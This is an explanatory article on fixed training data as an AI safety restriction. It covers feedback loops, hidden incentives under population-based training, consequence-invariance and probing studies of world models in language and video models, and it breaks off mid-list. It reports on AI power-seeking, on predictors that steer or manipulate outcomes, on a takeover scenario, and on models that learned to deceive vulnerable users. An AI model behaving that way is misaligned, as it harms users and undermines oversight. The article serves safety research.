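# Fixed training datasets as a limit on what an AI system learns about its physical environment

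## What a fixed training dataset is and what it is meant to limit

A fixed training dataset is data that developers finish collecting before they start training an AI system, and that the system does not add to during training. Some authors call it static data. Much of machine learning uses fixed datasets for convenience. For example, an image classifier learns from a set of labelled photographs, and its outputs do not affect which photographs it is trained on next.

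In AI safety, a fixed training dataset can also serve as a deliberate restriction, motivated by the concern that a system with a good model of the world is more likely to seek control of it. During training, a system confined to stored records cannot experiment on its surroundings and earns no reward for the effects of its outputs. It is an open question whether this keeps the system from learning how its physical surroundings work, and so from controlling them, and how much performance developers give up by imposing the restriction.

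### Prediction and reinforcement learning

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training program gives the model an example, scores the output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It then repeats this with the next example. The score is the training signal. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better.

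A model trained to estimate what is true or what comes next is a predictor. Its loss measures how far its output is from something already in the dataset, such as the next word of a document or the next reading of a thermometer. In reinforcement learning, the model outputs actions, and the reward measures how things turned out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as learning to control a dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time, partly in response to actions. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over a whole run of steps, so it can favor an action whose reward comes long after the model takes it.

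Reinforcement learning is normally online: the current policy acts, the results go into training, and the updated policy acts again. Many algorithms also reuse old experience from a buffer, but each new policy adds to it. In offline reinforcement learning, a different policy, possibly an unknown one, produced the data once, and the learning algorithm doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. Levine and colleagues want this for practical reasons. Trial and error is expensive with robots and dangerous with patients, and no clinician would let a half-trained policy choose treatments. The terms "online" and "offline" also apply to prediction. Learning is online when the system's own outputs help determine the data it trains on next, and offline when the dataset is fixed.

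### A heated building

Suppose a building has a boiler and a set of radiator valves. For several winters a caretaker has set the valves by hand, while a data logger recorded the valve settings, the weather and the room temperatures. The owner now wants a controller to do the caretaker's job. Developers could train one offline, on the logs, and install it once training is finished. Or they could install an untrained one and let it open and close valves through a winter, learning from how the room temperatures change.

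Either controller will do well only if something inside it captures how the rooms respond to the valves. This is its world model, meaning whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition and distinguishes the world model from the policy, which here gives the next valve setting. The world model gives a probability for each possible next state, *p*(next state | present state, action). In this case, that means predicting the room temperature if the valve moves to a given position. A policy can work without an explicit world model, though Zhu thinks that acting well often requires capturing some of the dynamics implicitly. Training data can be passive observations, such as ordinary video, which show how things change, or action-labelled records,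 such as the caretaker's logs, which also show what somebody did just before.

Control is the ability to bring the environment reliably into a chosen state. A heating controller, for example, is supposed to have the rooms warm when the first tenants arrive, whatever the weather. Control-seeking, which much of the literature calls power-seeking, is acting to gain or keep more control than the assigned task requires. A small example would be a heating controller that locked the caretaker out of the valves because manual overrides spoil its temperature record.

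### Three restrictions that are easily confused

The phrase "trained on fixed data" can suggest three restrictions at once: the system does not choose its data, it is not rewarded for the effects of its outputs, and its parameters do not change after training. Any one of these restrictions can hold without the other two.

Suppose a heating firm uses only fixed data to train twenty controllers, taken from the logs of buildings that caretakers run by hand. It then tries each controller for a week in a real building, keeps the one with the lowest fuel bill and deletes the rest. No controller added anything to its own dataset, but the firm still selected one based on the effects of its outputs. If the firm retrains that controller every year on new logs from other hand-run buildings, its parameters also change.

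A system can also shape its own training data without being rewarded for its effects. For example, a forecaster might predict tomorrow's room temperature and be trained only for accuracy. If the caretaker adjusts the valves in response to the forecast, and the developers retrain the forecaster every night on the day's readings, its forecasts affect the data it later learns from. The OECD definition of an AI system, which Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) take as their starting point in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, lists predictions among the outputs by which a system can influence its environment. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses loops of this type. In one of its models, the average outcome for a case *x* is *s*(*x*) + *β*(*x*)*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the deployed prediction, *s*(*x*) is the part of the outcome that does not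 depend on it, and *β*(*x*) is the strength with which the prediction moves the outcome. As long as *β* stays below a certain bound, the first predictor's influence on its successors shrinks geometrically with each round of retraining. This result concerns stability and does not rule out other problems. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a forum post whose author labels it brainstorming, describes how a pure predictor in an interactive setting could begin to give manipulative answers once its world model includes the interaction.

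For this reason, some researchers require more than the absence of a reward. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require consequence-invariance, which means that the effects of a model's deployed outputs do not influence any update or selection of the model. The nightly retraining and the firm's contest among twenty controllers both violate this requirement.

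A system with frozen parameters could have been trained in any way. Developers could let a controller learn by trial and error in the building for two winters, reward it for warm rooms and low fuel use, then permanently freeze its parameters. Freezing also does not stop all adaptation. A frozen controller still responds to the latest temperatures, and a frozen language model can pick up a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning.

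Some commercial systems meet none of the three restrictions. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company said it retrained Tab with online reinforcement learning, using data on which suggestions users accepted and rejected, and released new versions frequently throughout the day. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time. The company called the approach unusual.

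A controller trained by offline reinforcement learning on the caretaker's logs has a fixed dataset and may have frozen parameters. It has not yet acted, so it has earned no reward for its own outputs. But the logs can include rewards for what the caretaker did, and training uses them to find a policy that would warm the rooms. Unlike a predictor trained on the same logs, the controller is built to achieve an outcome, so an argument that holds for the predictor may not hold for the controller.

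Isolating a model from the real world is also different from fixing its training data. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a scenario in which a company trains a model in a laboratory, without interaction with the real world, then deploys many copies of it, and which ends in an AI takeover. The scenario is simplified, as its author acknowledges, but it illustrates the difference. The laboratory may contain simulators in which the model acts, sees results and collects rewards, and so runs as many experiments as its developers can pay for.

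### The argument for the restriction

Fixed training data is meant to make an AI system less dangerous by giving it a poorer model of what its actions do, and therefore less control over its environment.

Levine and colleagues, who wanted offline learning to work, support the claim about poorer models. They point out that if the dataset contains no examples of the actions that lead to good results, it may be impossible to discover them, because the algorithm cannot explore. They add that improving on the data requires answering "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not show. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a forum discussion of language models, similarly argues that a model trained to predict a static dataset from the internet later has to interact with the world, and for that it must learn the consequences of its own actions. If the caretaker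 never opened the valves fully on a mild afternoon, the logs contain no record of what would follow. An online controller could try it. Such a trial is an intervention in the strict sense, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take.

A less accurate model plausibly gives an AI system less control over its environment. For example, a heating controller that underestimates how long rooms take to warm will leave them cold at eight in the morning. It is harder to say how much accuracy a given degree of control requires, because a controller with a thermometer can correct many of its mistakes as it goes.

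The argument that less control means less danger rests on two claims. The first is that a system with little control could do less damage if it did seek more. This seems close to true by definition, at least for damage that takes planning, though a clumsy controller can still burst a pipe. The second is that such a system would be less inclined to seek control at all, which is probably the most contestable part of the argument. Bengio and colleagues summarise theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to acquire them. Making the system's world model worse does not necessarily remove that tendency.

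Bengio and colleagues do not rely on this chain of argument. They want their predictor to be as accurate as possible, and they expect safety to come from how it is trained rather than from limits on what it learns. So fixed data might be worth having even if every link in the chain were weak, though not for the sake of those limits.

There are two objections to the proposal. The first is that it limits performance. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post about agents that begin by imitating human data, says that further training with standard reinforcement learning would fix the agent's lack of capability but "would probably ruin" its safety advantages. The second is that a system trained on broad records may learn most of the world model anyway. As Zhu notes, internet text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model trained only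 to predict the next word may learn implicitly how actions change things. For example, it could learn from heating manuals what a fully open valve does on a mild day, even though the caretaker's logs don't cover that case.

These two objections are partly in tension. If records teach the system nearly everything, the restriction should barely reduce its usefulness, but it also does little to limit control. Larger gaps in the records would limit control more but also make the system less useful. The proposal looks best if the gaps are mainly in the knowledge that dangerous control would need, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

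### How developers train leading models in 2026

Leading language models first learn to predict stored data and are then trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so their training dataset is not fixed.

The fullest public account of such a process is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes a fully open family of models that is not at the very top of the field. The team trained its largest model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. Up to that point the model had only predicted tokens. The team then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, which took 4.7 days. The copies specialised in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each acted in an environment such as a sandbox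 (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a simulated user; a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured the behaviour that had succeeded. Afterwards the team merged the copies into one model and finished training it on demonstrations.

The largest companies publish less about their training, but the outline is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse datasets, followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web, private and synthetic data, followed by post-training. It also has a section on reward hacking (earning reward by unintended means) in the reinforcement learning environments. The later stages also seem to be becoming more important. *AI Safety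 Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international expert report of that name, says that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

Even stored data can come partly from AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra's training data included users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but no users' interactions with Astra itself. Although Astra did not choose its stored data, its predecessors helped produce them. Whether the dataset counts as fixed therefore depends on whether one considers Astra alone or the whole series of models.

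Current practice comes closer to keeping parameters frozen than to meeting any of the other restrictions. According to Cursor, most providers release a new model only every few months, under a new name.

The environments K2 Team names are also all software. A model trained in them can experiment with files, search queries and simulated customers, but not with physical equipment such as radiators. It still learns about heating a building largely from records, so the limits of records matter for today's models too, even though their training as a whole is not restricted to a fixed dataset.

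## How fixed data removes the reward for changing the world

While a system trains on a fixed dataset, nothing it does to the world can improve its score, which removes one reason it might have for influencing its surroundings. This is easier to establish than any limit the dataset puts on what the system can find out, but it depends on details of the training process that developers can get wrong without noticing.

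### The feedback loop

Take the room-temperature forecaster that its developers retrain every night. Suppose the caretaker worries about frozen pipes, and after any forecast below 10 degrees holds the rooms at a steady 20 for the rest of the week. Steady rooms are easy to forecast. The forecaster could then come to influence the building as follows:

1. On Monday it outputs a false forecast of 8 degrees.
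2. The caretaker reacts by holding the rooms at 20 degrees.
3. The data logger records steadier temperatures than it otherwise would have.
4. From Tuesday on, the forecaster's loss is lower.
5. Training shifts the parameters toward whatever produced the low loss. If it gives Monday's false alarm some of the credit, false alarms become more common.

Let *θ* stand for the forecaster's parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that affect what they predict, writes *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that emerges after developers deploy a model with those parameters. The average loss in use is then *L*(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), and a small change in *θ* alters it in two ways. Written loosely, since *D* is a whole distribution:

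d*L*/d*θ* = ∂*L*/∂*θ* + (∂*L*/∂*D*)(d*D*/d*θ*)

The term ∂*L*/∂*θ* is the gain from fitting the same data better, and the product after it is the gain from making the data easier to fit. With a fixed dataset, *D* does not depend on *θ*, so the product is zero and no training method can exploit it. The caretaker may still react to forecasts and the logger may still record the result, but those readings never enter the current training, so the loop breaks between steps 3 and 4.

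*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a forum post, makes the same point in terms of timing. When developers trained the language model GPT-3 to guess the next word of a document, somebody had probably written that word years earlier. The post calls this "postdiction" because the word is already fixed when the model guesses, and the guess cannot change it.

With nightly retraining the product is not zero, but ordinary gradient descent (the step-by-step parameter adjustment that most training uses) still leaves it out. It compares each forecast with the actual reading and treats the reading as if the forecast had no effect on it. A reply to *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* applies this to a language model that might output a plea for help to get easier text afterwards. Gradient descent discourages the plea because it is a bad guess at the next word, even if easier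 text would follow. The post's author answered that such behaviour could still appear as a side effect of a general search for patterns, without being rewarded.

Gradient descent also does not prevent drift. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a hypothetical case in which people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices and act on them, so that shares it expects to fall often rise instead. The model gradually stops predicting falls because it is fitted to data that its own predictions have altered, even though nobody rewarded it for moving prices.

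### Four cases

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) turned this loop into a testable question about incentives. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A collision alarm causes such a shift when it makes drivers brake, and this shift is welcome. A crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads also faces a shift, but the predictor didn't cause it. The paper's main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as a form of cheating.

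They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the equation, an incentive to shift the data is present when the product is not zero, and revealed when the training process responds to it.

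| Type of training | Incentive to shift the data | Do developers want the learner to pursue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Present | Yes |
| Myopic reinforcement learning, which counts only the immediate reward | Present | No |
| Supervised learning (prediction of known answers) on independent data | Absent | Does not arise |
| Supervised learning whose outputs shift the data | Present | No |

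A predictor trained on a fixed dataset belongs in the third row because its outputs do not affect the data. That is enough for the data to count as independent here. The strict definition requires each example to be a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, which hourly temperatures over a winter are not.

A hidden incentive can come back when developers change something that looks harmless, while an absent one stays absent whatever algorithm they choose. Krueger and colleagues mention offline training as a common way of hiding these incentives, and call it potentially brittle when practitioners do not understand what could reveal them.

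### How selection brings the incentive back

Their experiments add one such harmless-looking change, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This selection forms an outer loop around each learner's own training, but the performance measure stays the same.

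One test is a prediction problem much like the false alarm. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, *A* and *B*, that both average zero, so the best immediate guess for each is zero. But if its guess for *B* exceeds 0.5, *A* will have no variance at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on *B* from 1 to about 1.25, but lowers the error on *A* one step later by the whole of *A*'s usual variance. Over time this reduces total error whenever that variance is larger than 0.25. Krueger and colleagues count it as a failure because the learner is supposed to predict the numbers, not make them easier to predict.

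The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. The learner's discount factor is zero, so training counts only the immediate reward and the learner should defect every time. Cooperating shows that it has picked up an incentive to increase its future reward.

Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests. With population-based training, large populations often failed them, and shorter intervals made failure more likely. The outer loop compares how well learners performed, and a learner performs better if its environment has become easier, whatever the cause.

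Short-sighted scoring did not solve this, because the contest restored the incentive even when it took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperation goes along with good scores even though it does not cause them at that moment. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. With specially chosen starting conditions, the learner settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those conditions, it always learned to defect. The result still suggests that keeping a learner short-sighted is a less dependable safeguard than keeping its effects out of the data.

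They also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a topic raised a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders learned side by side, with a contest on accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, the contest made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. The contest produced less shift than plain training at low accuracy, and more only above 60% accuracy. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit this incentive, and that a test on a weak system could therefore miss the problem.

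Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, although with ten learners and a contest at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies there become so different that good behaviour in one is no longer good in another.

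These environments are all very small, and some shift is built into the recommender, as Krueger and colleagues stress. Although the experiments do not show how often real systems exploit such incentives, they show that a selection step can change how a learner uses its influence without changing its loss function. The heating firm's contest among its twenty log-trained controllers was such a step.

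### Consequence-invariance

A rule that fixes only the training data therefore leaves a gap, which Bengio and colleagues try to close with consequence-invariance. Under this requirement, the objective, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or desired.

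The result then depends only on the dataset and the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before any data. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records, the training target is the Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ), the probabilities that follow from updating the prior on those records. Developers choose checkpoints using measures computed from the same records. If they later observe the effects of the predictor's answers, they may add those observations to a larger dataset for a new training run, but not to the dataset for the current one. The current run therefore does not reward the predictor for manipulating future data.

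The requirement rules out feedback from predicted consequences as well as live feedback. Offline reinforcement learning fails it because it favours a controller for the warm rooms that its actions are expected to produce. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the same research programme, likewise excludes objectives that optimise anticipated future performance, as in planning with a learned model. So a fixed dataset removes the reward for influence when training a predictor, but not when training a policy.

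Bengio and colleagues also state this idea mathematically. They relabel possible futures by swapping some for others that were equally probable under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The posterior *P*ₙ meets this condition. A process that favoured one future over an equally probable one would not, because swapping the two would change which predictor it favoured.

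They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward step equals whatever probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between one quarter and three quarters, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that publishes three quarters whenever the number is below 10 and one quarter whenever it is above will be perfectly calibrated. It will also drive the number to 10, which accuracy alone cannot rule out.

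Invariance can rule out the steering predictor. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor's forecast of an upward step at *z* must equal one minus its forecast at −*z*. The steering predictor publishes three quarters at both 5 and −5, which breaks this condition. However, a predictor that steers toward 0 satisfies it, because swapping up and down leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the protection is stronger where there are more such symmetries. They also say that the formal property is hard to certify from a model's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain-language rule still needs work. The plain-language rule is probably more useful to developers, since they can check it by reading the training code and asking how the team chose the final model.

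### Predicting the effects of its own outputs

It may seem that a predictor trained this way must be ignorant of its own influence. That would make it inaccurate wherever people act on its forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues do not want it. They treat a published forecast as an intervention and mark it with the operator "do" from the mathematics of causation. One can then ask the predictor for

*Q*(rooms reach 20 degrees | Monday's conditions, do(published forecast = 8 degrees)).

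The trained predictor, *Q*, is asked what the caretaker would do after reading the published forecast. Training scores the answer against the posterior, as it does for any other question. No training signal passes back through the published value, so the predictor is never rewarded for which forecast was published. Developers can teach it how forecasts affect events by staging small situations in which a prediction influences an outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

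A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It can look for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it, and if there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that humans can audit. This is meant to keep forecasting separate from choosing which forecast comes true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, illustrates the danger of combining the two with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

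How well this works depends on the accuracy of the answers to questions of the form "what if you had said *q* instead?", which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The developers publish at most one forecast each Monday, so the logs contain no record of what the caretaker would have done after a different one.

### Hard cases

Suppose developers train ten versions of a chatbot on fixed data, release each for a week and keep the one with the highest user ratings. This violates consequence-invariance, because the ratings are an effect of deployed outputs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) show that user feedback can reward manipulation and deception. Language models they trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned both. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable,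 the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

Choosing among ten finished versions is a much weaker pressure than that. One choice gives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about what users reward, which is too little to build up an elaborate strategy but enough to pick a version that happens to flatter people. This information adds up over repeated rounds, as it did in population-based training. To use a fixed-data measure instead, the developers could keep the version that best predicts stored ratings of other people's texts. But if they used those ratings to estimate how much users would like each version's own answers, they would be ranking versions by predicted consequences, which the rule also forbids.

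Tuning settings is easier to overlook. The heating firm might retrain its forecaster from scratch on the same logs each time, but choose the penalty for forecasts that are too warm by checking which value led to the lowest fuel bills. No deployment data enter any training run, but the chosen penalty still carries information about the forecasts' effects, and the forecaster will now lean toward whatever kind of error saves fuel. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a classifier that artificially puts double weight on one class as having a preference. Tuning has a limited influence because a few settings cannot specify much behaviour. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop was more powerful partly because it copied the learners' parameters along with their settings.

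Bengio and colleagues would in principle allow a dataset to include records of an earlier model's deployment, including its outputs, as long as the new model learns from them as it would from any other evidence. They would store the text as a record that a particular source said something, leaving open whether the statement is true. The earlier model would then have shaped its successor's data without being rewarded for it.

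If developers keep only the conversations that users rated highly and train a new model to imitate them, the ratings act as a reward even though the dataset is fixed. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring the dataset and the prior to be neutral, and they exclude deliberately engineered data from their argument. For a company whose training data include years of its own models' conversations, neutrality may be the hardest of these conditions to verify, because nobody can judge it from the final training run alone.

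### Influence without a reward

Removing the reward for a behaviour does not prevent it. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, and has no incentive to preserve them either. A forecaster trained entirely on old logs will still affect the building whenever the caretaker acts on its forecasts.

A model trained on fixed data may still have goals that nobody rewarded. In a comment on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a reader argues that training might find a model with its own goals because such a model is a simple solution. The post's author replies that a model that cannot plan in the real world would be even simpler and would predict past data just as well, but is unsure. Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence-invariance does not settle the matter by itself, and add a separate argument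 that dangerous predictors are rare.

A model trained on fixed data can still learn how forecasts affect the world. A forecaster trained on logs of old forecasts and the caretaker's responses can learn that a forecast of 8 degrees leads to a week of steady heat. It gains nothing in training from using that fact. But Bengio and colleagues explicitly say that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent, and a planning program with its own goals could use the predictor to choose which forecast to publish.

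## What a model can learn about the physical world from records alone

A system that gains nothing by influencing its surroundings may still learn a great deal about them. How much depends partly on whether it can learn physics from records alone, without acting. A prominent idea in cognitive science is that learners can't do this, or at least not well, and that people understand the physical world because they have pushed, dropped and stacked things.

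### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment behind this idea dates from 1963. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day over eight weeks, put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and a mechanical linkage moved the other along with it. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Held and Hein then tested both on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart. The passengers showed no sign of doing so, and Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for learning to use vision.

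In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had made the kittens in the earlier experiment timid. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, which general timidity can't explain.

Differences in attention might explain the carousel result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment, but gave some passenger kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Experiments on people gave inconsistent results. Held's team found that people wearing prisms, which shift the visual scene sideways, adapted if they walked about but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair or they steered it themselves.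 Several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all.

Inattention is probably a smaller problem in machine learning, because a predictor's loss covers every word or frame in the dataset. If inattention caused the passengers' deficit, the carousel gives little reason to expect the same deficit in an AI model. Researchers can also test AI models directly by training them on records and examining what they learn.

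### Maps and game boards inside language models

Early tests of this kind used probes. A probe is a small, simple model that estimates some quantity from another model's activations, the intermediate numbers that model computes between input and output. In 2022 and 2023, researchers used probes on models trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes could recover the state of the board from the activations, although the training data contained only lists of moves.

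Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether language models contain a map of the world. They fed the names of almost 40,000 places into the Llama-2 family of models and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activations. Tested on places left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model reached an *R*² of 0.911, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A more flexible probe did only slightly better, which suggests that the model stores location in a roughly linear form. For places within New York City, most of which are obscure, *R*² was only 0.359.

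The geography might come from the probe's training rather than from the model, for example if the model stores only which country each city is in and the probe learns where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by fitting the probe without any places from one country, then testing it on places in that country. The error roughly doubled but stayed well below what chance would give. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance.

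Text alone can give a model a fair amount of geography. But a map is static, and Gurnee and Tegmark say that the representations they found are only an ingredient of a dynamic causal world model. A heating controller, for example, could have a perfect floor plan but no information about how quickly the rooms warm up.

### Laws and shortcuts

A model can also predict very well without a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes even suggested that they tracked the taxi's location.

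Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned the street map. In a variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. In the first, the model should accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection. In the second, the routes end at different intersections, and the model should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

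The taxi models did badly on these tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' answers implied and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. These errors affected route planning, which broke down when the researchers added detours.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on human championship games failed. Championship players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so a model can predict their moves without getting the rest of the game right. The survey's explanation is that a model recovers only as much of a world's structure as its data require. The caretaker's logs are more like championship games, since a competent caretaker rarely tries a foolish valve setting.

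Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked the same question about a physical law. They simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using 10 million sequences. On new solar systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation, which generated every orbit in the dataset, says that the force between two bodies is

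*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller, more specific dataset, this time of forces. A model that already contained the law should need few examples. Instead, it predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions, and got a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input led to the correct law each time.

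*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original model's failure to how it represented position, rather than to its inability to experiment on planets. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its representation of space was still imprecise, which matters because computing a force requires distances.

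Liu and colleagues gave their models plain numerical coordinates and added some noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the forces | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The version of the model given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The version given two positions, which are enough to determine a location and a velocity, computed forces. Both versions learned from stored orbits without intervening in them, so the first version's design kept it from finding Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues used probes, which show that the forces are present in the model but not that it would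 apply them to a new task, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues required. The ellipse-fitting version also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone may favor the shortcut, and a developer who looks only at the loss would choose it.

### Physical laws in video models

Video shows physical change more directly than text does. A video model learns to generate realistic frames, usually from a very large amount of footage, and its loss has no term for gravity or friction. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that such models learn regularities, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

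Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested how closely the motion in videos generated by ten current models matches the physical values in the prompt. They gave each model a picture of household objects and a prompt stating the gravity, friction and initial speed. They then replayed the scene in a physics simulator with many different values and looked for the value that best matched the generated motion. The error for gravity was 3.6% when they ran correct simulated videos through this procedure, and 73.5% for the best of the ten models. Asked for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, that model produced motion that fitted 11.8, somewhat more than the Earth's 9.8. In all ten models, the gravity in the video barely depended on the gravity in the prompt.

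I expect much of this comes from the data, to the extent that ordinary footage is filmed on Earth and rarely labeled with friction coefficients.

 

Training on suitable records reduced the errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on simulated videos in which gravity, friction and speed varied, then tested it on four types of interaction absent from those videos. Its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. However, the objects and ranges of values in the tests had appeared in training, and even with more accurate physical values, the model sometimes got the outcome wrong, such as whether a can tipped over.

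The videos a model generates may also understate what it has learned. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards on existing videos, some of which showed physically impossible events, and probed the models' activations along the way. For the best of three models, a linear probe separated possible from impossible videos with an average accuracy of 81.27%, where guessing would give 50%. Probing the compressed video the model took as input gave only chance accuracy, so the model's own processing had made the difference detectable to the probe. The videos these models generate can nevertheless break the same physical laws.

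In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of a single law. They fine-tuned six video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received a first frame and the ceiling's movement, and had to generate the lamp's swing. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

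The researchers checked three properties, each harder to detect in the training videos than the one before:

1. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
2. The lamp should rise at both ends of its swing, because the rod keeps it on a circle. Five models did this accurately.
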